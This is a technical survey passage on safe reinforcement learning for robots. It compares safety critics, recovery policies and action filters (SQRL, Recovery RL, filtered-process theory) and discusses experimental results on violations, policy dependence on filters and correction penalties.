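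With the threshold ε set to 0.05, the agent went around the pits, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed the bridge. The researchers conclude that the threshold lets a user choose how much risk to accept. A higher threshold also makes the filter respond later. With a discount of 0.65, the critic rejects an inevitable failure from up to six steps away when ε = 0.05, but from only three when ε = 0.2.

The second problem used the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that learned to run at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. During fine-tuning, the robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often with SAC, which had no safety critic. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, because SAC's exploration caused falls that ended episodes early and sharply reduced reward.

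This is good evidence for the complete method when the task changes, but weaker evidence for the frozen filter alone, because the SAC robot had no critic in either phase. SQRL's advantage combines the effects of the mask, the safety term in the policy's objective and any benefits from the different pre-training.

In the third problem, a simulated five-fingered hand must rotate a cube without dropping it. The hand first practised quarter turns and then had to turn the cube an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC was better at the task. SQRL's filter was overcautious, likely because the larger turn needs hand and cube positions that were rare in pre-training, or that usually ended in a drop because the policy was still clumsy. A frozen critic cannot correct this error, because the mask blocks the actions that would show these positions to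 be safe, and the critic would not learn from such an action even if the mask allowed it.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared freezing a transferred safety model with training it further. Their model predicts how many steps remain before a violation, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input. They trained the model on a button-pressing task and transferred it to a goal-reaching task. A new policy with the frozen model learned faster and met the safety limit sooner than one without it. But a model trained from scratch on the new task led to better final performance, because the hazards were distributed differently there. When the transferred model was trained further, the policy matched that performance and met the limit sooner. An incorrect prediction probably does less harm in this design than in SQRL, since the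 policy can learn to ignore it.

### What the friction test can show

In another version of the Minitaur experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25% during fine-tuning instead of raising its target speed. The result shows that the complete system can cope with a modest change in one physical quantity while the policy keeps learning, though they present it as evidence that SQRL works when the dynamics change.

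The test provides much less evidence about whether the old critic was still accurate. A fall ends the episode and with it any future reward, so training under the new friction favored avoiding falls even without a filter. The fall rate could therefore be low because the policy adapted well, even if the critic had become less reliable. A direct test would compare the critic's scores with how often the robot fell afterwards at the new friction. Another would run the same policy with the old critic and with one retrained at the new friction, and count the falls under each.

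The change increased friction, which often makes a robot less likely to slip, so the critic may have been out of date in a harmless way. Extra friction can also make a foot catch on the ground, but a floor with less grip would have been a harder test of whether the critic allows actions that have become dangerous.

The short horizon may also have helped the critic transfer. A critic that responds mainly to failures a few steps away can rely on signs such as a body already tipping over, and these look much the same at any friction. It would then transfer well because it detects falls late, when there may be little time left to prevent them.

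The researchers also trained a Minitaur with random variation in foot friction and in the masses of its body and legs. This helps if the real robot's dynamics are within the range covered in training. But if the critic cannot observe the friction, it has to learn the average risk across floors. Suppose an action causes a fall 30% of the time on the most slippery tenth of floors and never on the others. The average risk is 3%, so a critic with a 10% threshold would allow the action even on the slippery floors.

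The alternative is to collect data under the new dynamics and update the critic. Luo and colleagues trained a critic on recordings from several environments so that it would adapt quickly, then updated it with a small dataset from a new one. This reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods. For a simulated running robot with a disabled joint, performance dropped little when the update used 10,000 new transitions, but results were worse with 5,000 or fewer. The robot moved at random in the new conditions to generate this data, and the full set of 40,000 transitions contained about 2,400 violations.

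## A second policy that takes over when risk is high

SQRL's fallback is limited by the actions the task policy proposes. A separate recovery policy removes this dependence. It learns only to reduce risk, and it can brake hard even if the task policy never would. The designer has to decide whether the safety critic and the recovery policy should keep learning alongside the task policy. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, keeps updating both. A more recent system, for agents that learn to reach many goals, freezes its safety policy before the task policy starts learning.

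### Learning from recorded violations

Recovery RL starts with recordings that include constraint violations. For navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed a simulated agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper has to pull out one block without toppling any others, they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. The recordings do not have to show a success, and only a small part of them has to show violations. In the block task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions were violations, as were 1,163 of 10,000 in a maze.

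The algorithm uses these recordings to train a safety critic, with the same kind of Bellman equation as SQRL's, and a recovery policy that chooses actions with the lowest possible risk score. Task learning then begins. At each step the task policy proposes an action a_task, and the system executes

a = a_task if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and a_rec otherwise.

Here a_rec is the recovery policy's action and ε is the risk threshold, as in SQRL. The recovery policy stays in control until the task policy proposes an action that passes the check.

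The recovery policy comes in two versions. The model-free version is a network trained to directly output actions with low critic scores. The model-based version learns to predict the next state. At every step, it compares hundreds of action sequences by predicting where each would lead over the next 5 to 15 steps and adding up the critic's scores. It then executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total.

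The critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then letting the task policy continue, with the recovery policy taking over when needed. The correct estimate therefore depends on the task policy. Suppose the recovery policy can always stop the car from its present position, but the task policy then drives towards a more dangerous corner, where one run in ten ends in a crash. The critic counts part of that later risk against the present action.

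In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object that such a filter can block actions from which the system could easily have recovered. Their method scores an action by the risk if the backup policy took over immediately afterwards and kept control. Changes to the task policy don't alter that risk, but they can lead the system into states where the estimate of it is poor. A critic for the whole system has to keep learning because the task policy keeps changing.

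RECREG also treats the threshold differently, because its guarantee limits the chance of a violation over a whole run. The risks allowed at the individual steps must add up to no more than that limit. If the limit is 5% and a run lasts 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.05% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli concede that an equal split is usually too cautious and describe ways to carry unused risk forward. Recovery RL applied thresholds between 5% and 35% to a discounted risk at every step, and it has no guarantee for the whole run.

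### Which action the task policy learns from

Suppose the car is 7 m from the wall. Its task policy proposes accelerating, but the recovery policy brakes instead, so the car slows down and earns little reward. When the learning algorithm stores this step, it can record either the braking that happened or the acceleration that the task policy proposed.

If the stored transition records the braking, the task policy learns the value of braking near the wall but gets no evidence about accelerating there. It estimates the value of accelerating from other places, such as the open road, where accelerating earned high reward. It may therefore keep proposing to accelerate near the wall indefinitely. Recovery RL avoids this by *relabelling* the transition, which means storing the proposed action with the reward and next state that followed the override. The task policy then learns that proposing to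 accelerate near the wall leads to a slow car and little reward.

Recovery RL stores every step twice, once with the action the task policy proposed and once with the action the car executed. The task policy learns from the proposed actions. This relabelling treats the recovery policy as part of the car. If the recovery policy brakes whenever the task policy proposes accelerating near a wall, the task policy learns that accelerating there slows the car. The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from the executed actions. If the critic learned from relabelled steps, its data would show the car accelerating towards the wall without harm.

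The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action when a filter is in use. This is clearly right for a safety critic. But if the task policy's value estimates are trained the same way, relabelling or some other mechanism is needed to discourage proposals that the filter always rejects.

Goodall and Belardinelli consider relabelling insufficient, because a rejected proposal can still get a high value if good rewards follow the rescue. They instead give every rejected action a value of zero. This works in their setting because all rewards are zero or positive, so a rejected action is never valued above a permitted one. But in Recovery RL's block task, the reward is −1 at every step until the gripper lifts the block. Zero would be the highest value available there, so the task policy would learn to propose actions that get overridden unless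 the designer first shifted the rewards.

The effect of relabelling also depends on the learning algorithm. Recovery RL trains its task policy with SAC, an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from stored actions that another policy chose. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) accept relabelling for off-policy algorithms but argue that it biases *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy produced the data. In their experiments, however, the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a set region, whatever the task policy proposes. The proposed action then doesn't affect what follows, so its average contribution to the update is zero, and relabelling should add noise rather than bias.

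### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on two open navigation tasks, a maze, a second maze in which the agent received only camera images, and two versions of the block task. In the harder version, the gripper had to avoid a second arm that moved back and forth through the workspace. Every violation ended the episode. They compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods and with unconstrained SAC, and ran each method ten times per task.

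Their main measure was

(1 + successes) / (1 + violations),

counted from the start of training. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the best earlier method. On the navigation tasks both recovery policies worked well. On the block tasks the model-based one did much better, perhaps because planning several steps ahead makes up for errors in the critic's score for any single action.

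The ratio is convenient for comparing methods that trade safety against progress, but it doesn't show how many violations occurred. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 999 successes and 99 violations. With 99 successes, the first violation cuts the score from 100 to 50. An agent that never moves scores 1, which is more than an agent with 9 successes and 19 violations scores. The separate counts do support the main result. In most tasks, Recovery RL succeeded at least about as often as the best alternative, with few violations. In the block task with the moving arm, another method had more successes.

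The ratio also leaves out the violations in the recordings. This is fair when comparing methods that received the same recordings, but it makes them all look better than they should compared with unconstrained SAC, which received none. If failures break the machine, the total should include the deliberate failures in the recordings.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. It had to bring its instrument tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided only by small images from an overhead camera. The critic trained on 6,000 recorded transitions, 649 of them with violations. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. This evidence is more limited than the simulated results because each method had only three runs and Recovery RL was compared with only two alternatives: unconstrained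 SAC and a method that adds the critic's score to the task policy's objective. A second test on the same robot, with an invisible zone to avoid instead of obstacles, gave the same ranking.

Removing parts of the system one at a time, on the easier block task, showed which of them mattered:

- Without pretraining on the recordings, performance fell sharply, because the system had to discover violations by committing them.
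- Without further updates to the critic and the recovery policy during task learning, it fell much less.
- Without relabelling, the gripper rarely completed the task at all.
- With 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, the system still did well, but smaller sets made it clearly worse. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, about 18 transitions with violations were enough.

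Stopping the updates had only a small effect, which is encouraging for frozen filters. But the conditions were favourable, because the recordings came from around the same blocks the gripper would later handle and the dynamics stayed the same. A frozen filter also helps the task policy. While the critic is still learning, the system may execute a proposal in one episode and override the same proposal in the next, so the task policy has to learn in an environment that keeps changing. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the standard theory of policy learning applies to their task policy only if the recovery mechanism stays fixed after pretraining.

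### A safety policy fixed in advance

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, built a system that meets this condition. They observe that hikers can walk safely over unfamiliar ground because keeping one's balance works in much the same way everywhere. A machine's dynamics usually do not depend on its goal either, so a safety policy that never receives the goal as an input should remain valid for every goal.

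They tested the idea in two simulations. In the first, a cart on a 4.8 m track balances a pole while moving to a chosen position. In the second, a drone flies to chosen points inside a box. A mistake means the pole leans more than about 23 degrees, the drone tilts too far, or either machine leaves its permitted space. Both machines are unstable, so doing nothing soon leads to a mistake, and both can reach states from which no action can prevent one.

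The safety policy trains first, for 2 million steps on the cart-pole and 2.5 million on the drone, from starting states all over the permitted range. It earns a reward of 1 at every step in a calm region, where the machine is upright and nearly still, and 0 elsewhere. If the policy needs T steps to reach this region and then stays there, its discounted return is x = γᵀ/(1 − γ), so

T = log((1 − γ)x) / log γ.

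A critic that predicts the return also predicts how many steps the safety policy needs to calm the machine. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a predicted return of 74 corresponds to 30 steps and a return of 49.5 to 70 steps.

This time is the main measure of risk, but it is unreliable close to failure. The true time jumps from a finite number to infinity once recovery is impossible, whereas a neural network's output changes smoothly, so the network tends to predict a long but finite time in those states. A second critic therefore predicts how close the machine will come to one of its limits. If that distance is too small, the filter sets the risk to 500 steps, the length of an episode. Each critic is a group of five networks that predict a range of outcomes, and the filter uses the average of the worst 10%.

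Two thresholds then determine which policy acts. On the cart-pole, the safety policy takes over when it would need more than 70 steps to calm the machine. It returns control only when the goal policy proposes an action that would leave the safety policy needing 30 steps or fewer. Between these thresholds, whichever policy has control keeps it. A thermostat uses the same kind of gap, called *hysteresis*, to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

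| Cart-pole thresholds: take over / give back | Mistakes | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 70 | very many | more |
| 30 / 30 | none in any run | very few |
| 70 / 30 | few | best compromise |

On the drone, by contrast, a single threshold gave the fewest mistakes, and a gap between two thresholds made the system less stable. The designer therefore has to find suitable settings for each machine.

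The filter decides whether to take over by scoring the safety policy's next action and ignores the goal policy's proposal, a weakness that Recovery RL avoids. If the safety policy would need 69 steps from the present state, the filter passes any proposal, even one that would put the pole beyond rescue at the next step. Thananjeyan and colleagues considered a critic that scores only states, but preferred one that also scores the proposed action because it can block a bad action before the system reaches a dangerous state.

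After pretraining, the safety policy and its critics stay fixed while a new goal policy learns from scratch, for 500,000 steps on the cart-pole and a million on the drone. The goal policy learns from the executed actions, without Recovery RL's relabelling, yet still learns to reach goals. One likely reason is that its training uses the lowest estimate from a set of value networks, 50 on the cart-pole and 10 on the drone. Their estimates differ for actions the system has never executed, so the lowest one tends to be low for proposals the filter always overrides. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose this method to prevent inflated estimates in general, but it should also discourage such proposals.

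Over all of training, the worst cart-pole run had 27 mistakes and the worst drone run had 7, while some runs had none. An ordinary learner without a filter made far more on both machines. The filter reduced the share of goals that the finished cart-pole policy reached to about 70%, compared with 98% without a filter. Most of the missed goals lay near the ends of the track, where the safety policy kept turning the cart back. On the drone, the success rate was almost the same as without a filter, though it varied more between runs.

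The number of mistakes depended heavily on which safety policy the system used. For the cart-pole, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies with the same algorithm, simulator and amount of training but different random seeds, then used each in three runs. One allowed no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. If the safety policy is frozen, any gaps left by pretraining remain in every later task, because the policy can't learn from mistakes. The researchers propose fine-tuning it during exploration, among other improvements.

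A fixed switching rule can also go out of date as the task policy improves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, argue that the robot then needs less help, so a rule learned beforehand will intervene too often. Their system keeps learning when to help, and regularly makes the task policy act unaided for a while to test how good it has become. Over five tasks on a real robot arm, it succeeded in 90% of attempts, against 84% for an earlier version with a fixed intervention rule, and people had to step in far less. The experiments measured success and human help rather than violations, so they show that adaptive switching helps learning but not that it is safer.

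### Failures after takeover

Every cart-pole mistake that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues analysed happened while the safety policy was in control, after the filter had detected the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues had found the same pattern in most of their tasks. The table gives the share of Recovery RL's violations that occurred with the recovery policy active. It also gives the warning that the critic's settings allow, calculated as for SQRL. This is the largest number of steps before an inevitable failure at which an exact score still exceeds the threshold. Where two numbers appear, the first is for model-free recovery and the second for model-based.

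| Task | Longest warning | Violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 steps / 2 steps | 83% / 86% |
| Blocks | 4 steps / 6 steps | 95% / 98% |
| Blocks with moving arm | 6 steps / 8 steps | 55% / 27% |
| Maze from images | 5 steps / 5 steps | 72% / 58% |
| Surgical robot | 5 steps | 0% |

The surgical robot is an exception, because all of its violations happened while the task policy was in control, which means the critic had missed the danger. The critic also missed most of the violations for the moving arm with model-based recovery. A better recovery policy would have prevented few violations in these two cases, because the system did not switch to it before most of them.

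The failures that did follow a takeover could have happened because the switch came too late or because the recovery policy was too weak. In the car example, full braking from 10 m/s on a dry road takes 6.25 m. If the recovery policy takes over 6 m from the wall, the switch is too late and the car will crash even under full braking. If the policy takes over at 8 m but brakes at only 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop and crashes, although full braking would have stopped it in time. The shares in the table don't distinguish between these causes, and Thananjeyan and colleagues count late detection as a failure of recovery. In the maze, a warning of two steps leaves little time for any recovery policy, so late switching is a plausible cause there.

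Researchers can learn more by restarting the machine from the exact states in which the recovery policy took over. Daneshmand and colleagues did this for three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant and a model of the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Each had a frozen recovery policy that had learned only to stand. While learning to move, the task policy also imitated the recovery policy's actions, but only from takeovers that had prevented a fall.

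| Robot | Takeovers that prevented a fall | Reduction in falls compared with PPO | Reduction when falls in recovery training count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.8% | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 91.3% | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 97.0% | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The Ant's recovery policy was the weakest, probably because its training reward penalised the large joint forces the robot needs to catch itself. But its success rate also depended on the task policy. When the task policy learned without imitating successful recoveries, the same frozen recovery policy prevented a fall in only 70.4% of takeovers, because takeovers began in worse states, although the dynamics were unchanged. These rates come from one training run for each version, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but they illustrate how further training of a task policy can make a frozen safety component less reliable.

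The last column of the table shows how much of the benefit depends on practicing where falls do no damage. The Ant fell 17,723 times while its recovery policy was learning. In a simulator, those falls are harmless, and several tasks can share the resulting policy. On the real machine, they would offset about half of the falls that the system prevents on a single task.

A sufficiently poor recovery policy is worse than none. On another simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing the recovery policy before any task training begins, by putting the robot in states from which it would otherwise fall and counting how often the policy prevents the fall. On the Walker2D, this count predicted how well the whole system would perform, whereas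 the reward the recovery policy had earned in its own training did not. A similar test might have distinguished the cart-pole's best safety policy from its worst before either had caused a mistake.

A more direct remedy for late switching is to check the handover itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the filter uses a learned model of the dynamics to predict what would happen if the backup policy took over after the proposed action. It allows the action only if the backup policy could return the system, within a set number of steps, to a region where that policy can keep the system safe. This tests the actual backup policy, including its weaknesses, from the state where it would take over. The prediction depends on the learned model, so a change in the dynamics can make it unreliable too.

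### Uncertainty as a second trigger

In a typical failed cart-pole episode, the five networks' predictions of the recovery time began to differ widely before the mistake. The spread between predictions rose and fell as control passed between the two policies, because the goal policy was steering the cart into states that the safety policy had seldom visited in its own training. The outputs of Ju and colleagues' critics likewise differed more in conditions unlike their training data. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using the spread in predicted recovery times in the switching rule but did not test it.

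Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, did test such a rule, with a different measure of uncertainty. Their critic is trained to output four numbers, m, ν, α and β, instead of a single score. The first gives the predicted risk. The other three give the uncertainty of that prediction,

β / (ν(α − 1)),

which shrinks as ν and α grow, and training lets these grow where the data support the prediction. When the researchers trained the critic on more recordings of one kind of failure, its uncertainty about that failure fell, as it should. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold. It learned beforehand from human operators who steered the robot back from near-failures, and it stays fixed.

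For a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector, an unsafe event meant pressing too hard or touching a protected part of the circuit board. Each version of the system trained in three separate three-hour sessions with the same recovery policy.

| What triggers the recovery policy | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score from a critic like SQRL's | 35 | 68% |
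| Risk score from the new critic | 32 | 66% |
| Risk score or uncertainty from the new critic | 15 | 83% |

The new critic's risk score alone brought little improvement, so almost all of the gain came from the second trigger, uncertainty. Adding this trigger also reduced unsafe events by 34% and 14% in two simulated tasks. Across the three tasks, using both triggers led to 31% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone, which can miss situations that are familiar to the robot but dangerous.

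Of the alternatives to the new critic, a group of separate networks like the one used for the cart-pole predicted failures best. It took about 8 milliseconds per decision on the USB task, compared with 2.6 for the single network. The arm chose only ten actions a second, so either would have been fast enough.

Monitoring uncertainty still missed many failures. When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects to the scene and changed the cable's layout, the critic detected only 57% of the unsafe attempts, down from 82% in the familiar scene. The warning can also come too late. If the critic is uncertain because the safety policy has rarely been in such a state, handing over control puts an inexperienced policy in charge at a difficult moment. The cart-pole's safety policy was in this position when the pole fell. An uncertainty trigger would have to act while the cart was still in states the safety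 policy could handle.

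## Treating the filter as part of the environment

Recovery RL's relabelling treats the filter as part of the task policy's environment, and Oh and colleagues build a theory on this idea. They prove that, with a perfect filter, an ordinary learning algorithm in that environment never causes a failure and can still reach the best performance that safety allows. With the imperfect filters available in practice, the task policy may come to depend on the filter or earn reward from unsafe actions that the filter fails to block.

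### The perfect filter

The theory starts from the largest safe set, written Ω*. In a state s inside it, an action is safe if every next state it could produce also lies in Ω*. Let A(s) be the set of these safe actions. The filter φ takes the state and the proposed action a, and returns the action to execute, φ(s, a). It is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- *Safe output*: φ(s, a) is in A(s) for every proposed action a.
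- *No needless change*: φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A(s).

The task policy then learns in a *filtered process*, with the dynamics and reward

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)),

where P gives the probability of the next state s′. The task policy gets no information about the filter, and its reward contains no safety term.

### Safety, convergence and optimality

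The theorem's first claim is that the system never leaves the safe set Ω*, whatever sequence of task policies training produces. As in Hsu and colleagues' proof, this holds because every episode starts in Ω* and the filter executes only actions that keep the system there.

The second claim is that ordinary convergence results still hold with the filter in place. If the dynamics, the reward and the filter do not change with time, neither does the filtered process, and its rewards are bounded if the original ones are. Standard convergence proofs therefore apply to it. An algorithm with such a proof, such as Q-learning with a table of values, also converges with the filter, as long as it still tries the relevant actions often enough. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it adds no guarantee for an algorithm that had none without the filter.

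The third claim is that the best policy in the filtered process, run through the filter, earns as much as the best safe policy. The optimal value V of a state satisfies a Bellman equation that picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted later value. In the filtered process, the policy chooses among all actions and the filter then changes some of them. In the original problem, the policy may choose only safe actions. But the two choices have the same result:

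max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] } = max over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

On the left, s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two problems have the same optimal values. Oh and colleagues also show that no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from outside Ω*, so the comparison leaves out no safer alternative.

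### Which conditions prevent erosion

The safe-output condition, together with a safe start, protects against erosion because that condition covers every possible proposal and does not depend on the reward. If the reward changes during training, the safety claim still covers the whole history, but the claims about convergence and optimality have to be applied again for the new reward.

The no-needless-change condition matters only for performance. A filter that always brakes satisfies the safe-output condition, but the car never reaches its destination. A filter could also keep the car inside a smaller safe set than Ω* and pass every action that keeps it there. By the same argument, learning behind that filter can reach the best policy within the smaller set, which may earn less reward but is just as safe.

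The dynamics and the failure set must both stay fixed, because together they determine which actions are safe. Oh and colleagues note that one filter then works for any number of task policies. In the rain, the car's dry-road filter no longer meets the safe-output condition, so the theorem no longer applies. The same happens if a lorry parks in a lane that the designers had assumed was empty. The theorem also requires every possible next state to lie in Ω*, so a robot with a small, unavoidable chance of falling at each step has no safe set and gets no guarantee.

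### The Goal and Circle tests

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe learning. A small wheeled vehicle drives past four pillars to a goal in the Goal task, and follows a circle as fast as it can in the Circle task. Hitting a pillar or crossing the square wall around the arena is a violation and ends the episode.

Both filters use a learned fallback policy but differ in how they check a proposed action. The value filter scores the action with a learned safety critic and switches to the fallback when the score is too low. The look-ahead filter simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It allows the action only if the vehicle comes almost to a halt in that time, since a stationary vehicle among fixed obstacles stays safe. This filter uses the true simulator, so its predictions are exact. A real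 vehicle would need a model of its own dynamics, and errors in that model could let unsafe actions through.

Oh and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds. The filtered task policies used SAC, and the baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter. They counted violations over the first 100,000 steps on Goal and the first 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
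|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with look-ahead filter | none in any run | same as SAC | highest |
| SAC with value filter | some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | same as SAC | similar to SAC |
| SAC | most on Circle | high | below look-ahead filter |
| CPO | most on Goal | much lower, catches up with more training | very low, reaches SAC's level with more training |

On Circle, the look-ahead filter also made learning faster. The task rewards speed near a wall, so an unfiltered vehicle probably loses many episodes to crashes, while the filtered one keeps collecting useful experience.

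The zero count matches the proof's prediction for a filter with an exact simulator. The value filter is closer to what engineers could use on hardware, but its results depended on tuning. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds on each task and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations. On a real machine, that search would cause violations. The counts also leave out any crashes while the fallback was learning. That learning took 2 million steps, 20 times the step budget for Goal.

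These runs test whether a policy can learn safely from scratch. No policy moved from one reward to another, so the runs do not test erosion directly. The proof covers that case because it holds for any sequence of policies.

### Policies that depend on the filter

The theorem's guarantee covers the actions that the system executes, but the policy's proposals can be as unsafe as before. If the car is 7 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the filter brakes fully whether the policy proposes to hold speed, accelerate gently or accelerate hard, so the reward and next state are the same in all three cases. A policy that proposes hard acceleration there can therefore be optimal in the filtered process, even though it would drive into the wall without the filter.

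Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect *action aliasing*. Because the filter turns many unsafe proposals into one safe action, an accurate value function is flat across them, and its gradient gives the policy no reason to move back towards safe proposals. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

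r(s, φ(s, a)) − α ‖a − φ(s, a)‖².

Under a perfect filter, the penalty need not lower the best achievable return, since the policy can avoid it by proposing the action the filter would have executed. In practice, a policy that explores at random near the boundary incurs the penalty often, so a large α can make it too cautious.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) had earlier measured how much policies depend on their filters. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, they trained 880 agents with various filters and penalties, tested them with the filter on and off, and found that agents sometimes become dependent. With one type of filter, PPO agents that learned to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions succeeded in 92% of attempts with the filter on and 34% with it off. A small penalty for each override narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions,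 agents trained with the penalty did equally well with the filter on or off, and agents that balanced a pendulum showed no dependence. The outcome also varied between random seeds.

Penalizing blocked moves does not always help. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that learned to play a two-player snake game behind a filter. When the filter was removed, they did worse than an agent trained without one, even if they had lost 100 points for each blocked move during training. The agent trained without a filter had crashed during training and so had learned to avoid crashing.

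Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the penalty systematically in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Their simulated drone followed a figure of eight while a filter planned 20 steps ahead and changed the proposed thrusts as little as possible. The filtered runs also started every episode from a state the filter had certified as safe. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
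|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the drone could barely fly its course once the filter was off. With α at 10 or more, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but every version violated the constraints when the researchers removed the filter. A steady return is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe by itself. The policies trained without a filter got higher returns when they flew without one, probably because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area and following it exactly meant breaking the constraint.

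In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a humanoid robot in simulation with a safety filter, then deliberately remove the filter. It uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of a safe set, and an extra reward term discourages proposed actions that need correcting. The real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, which saves computation and avoids relying on noisy state estimates at every step. A policy can therefore learn much of the filter's caution, but it does not inherit the filter's guarantee, as *HULK* (2026) acknowledges for a humanoid trained in the same way. If the policy keeps learning after deployment, reward updates can also change the weights that hold this caution, so removing the filter is more defensible once training has ended.

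A correction penalty is useful even if the filter is meant to stay on permanently, because it reduces the danger, raised by Anisimov and colleagues, that a reckless policy will go unnoticed until the filter fails. Ju and colleagues pursue the same aim by adding a term to the policy's training loss that pulls each proposal towards its filtered version.

### Adding the filter only at the end

A filter can also hurt the performance of a policy that has never trained with it, because the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw this on a real drone, where training with the filter raised the return from 264 to 316 out of 375.

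*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in a competitive game between two simulated four-legged robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a field, and each tries to reach the other's line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The researchers first train a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. They then train the task policies to play against each other behind this filter, and keep the same filter when the robots compete.

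The theorem also extends to two players. Suppose both filters are perfect and the policies are at an equilibrium in the filtered game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Then the executed policies are at an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. This holds because a perfect filter leaves safe actions alone, so any safe change that helped a player in the original game would also have helped in the filtered game. Each executed policy is *non-exploitable* by opponents who also play safely, meaning that no such opponent can hold it below the value of the game.

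In a tournament, the researchers compared their method with four ways of training a single policy for both safety and success. They tested each of these policies without the filter and with the filter added at the end.

| Training method | Win rate: no filter / filter added | Safe games: no filter / filter added |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56% / 51% | 84% / 88% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 53% / 54% | 76% / 89% |
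| CPO | 38% / 41% | 65% / 84% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37% / 45% | 69% / 92% |
| Behind the filter from the start | – / 77% | – / 90% |

Adding the filter after training made every policy safer, and some became about as safe as the policy that had trained with it, but none came close to that policy's win rate. Wu and colleagues explain that the other policies had not learned to "cooperate with the filter", so they triggered unnecessary overrides. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter after training sometimes lowered the win rate sharply. The policy whose training episodes had ended at each violation won 68% of games without the filter and 46% with it.

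The method also performed best against a human opponent on a real field, although with only ten trials in each role. The robot completed its task in 70% of trials in both roles, and avoided violations in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender. Even in simulation, one game in ten included a violation, and Wu and colleagues leave open what guarantee remains when the filter makes errors.

### A filter that learns alongside the policy

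FAITH, the system by Zhang and colleagues that corrects actions with a separate network, trains its filter and task policy at the same time. It uses a harm function h(s) that is positive in the failure set and grows with the severity of the violation. The safety critic estimates the worst harm that will occur if the system takes action a now and then does everything it can to limit harm:

Q(s, a) = max { h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

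A backup policy learns to supply the minimising action a′. Like RECREG's risk estimate, the score is defined for an agent that acts as safely as it can after the current action, so fine-tuning the task policy does not change the score's correct value.

The filter network adds a correction to the proposal and learns to minimise

‖a_exec − a‖² + λ max { 0, Q(s, a_exec) + δ },

where a_exec is the corrected action, δ is a safety margin and λ sets the weight of safety against staying close to the proposal. During each update of the task policy, the filter stays fixed and the policy learns from reward alone. Zhang and colleagues use Oh and colleagues' theorem to show that, with a perfect filter, this would find the best safe policy. They are clear that the learned filter is only an approximation and has no such guarantee.

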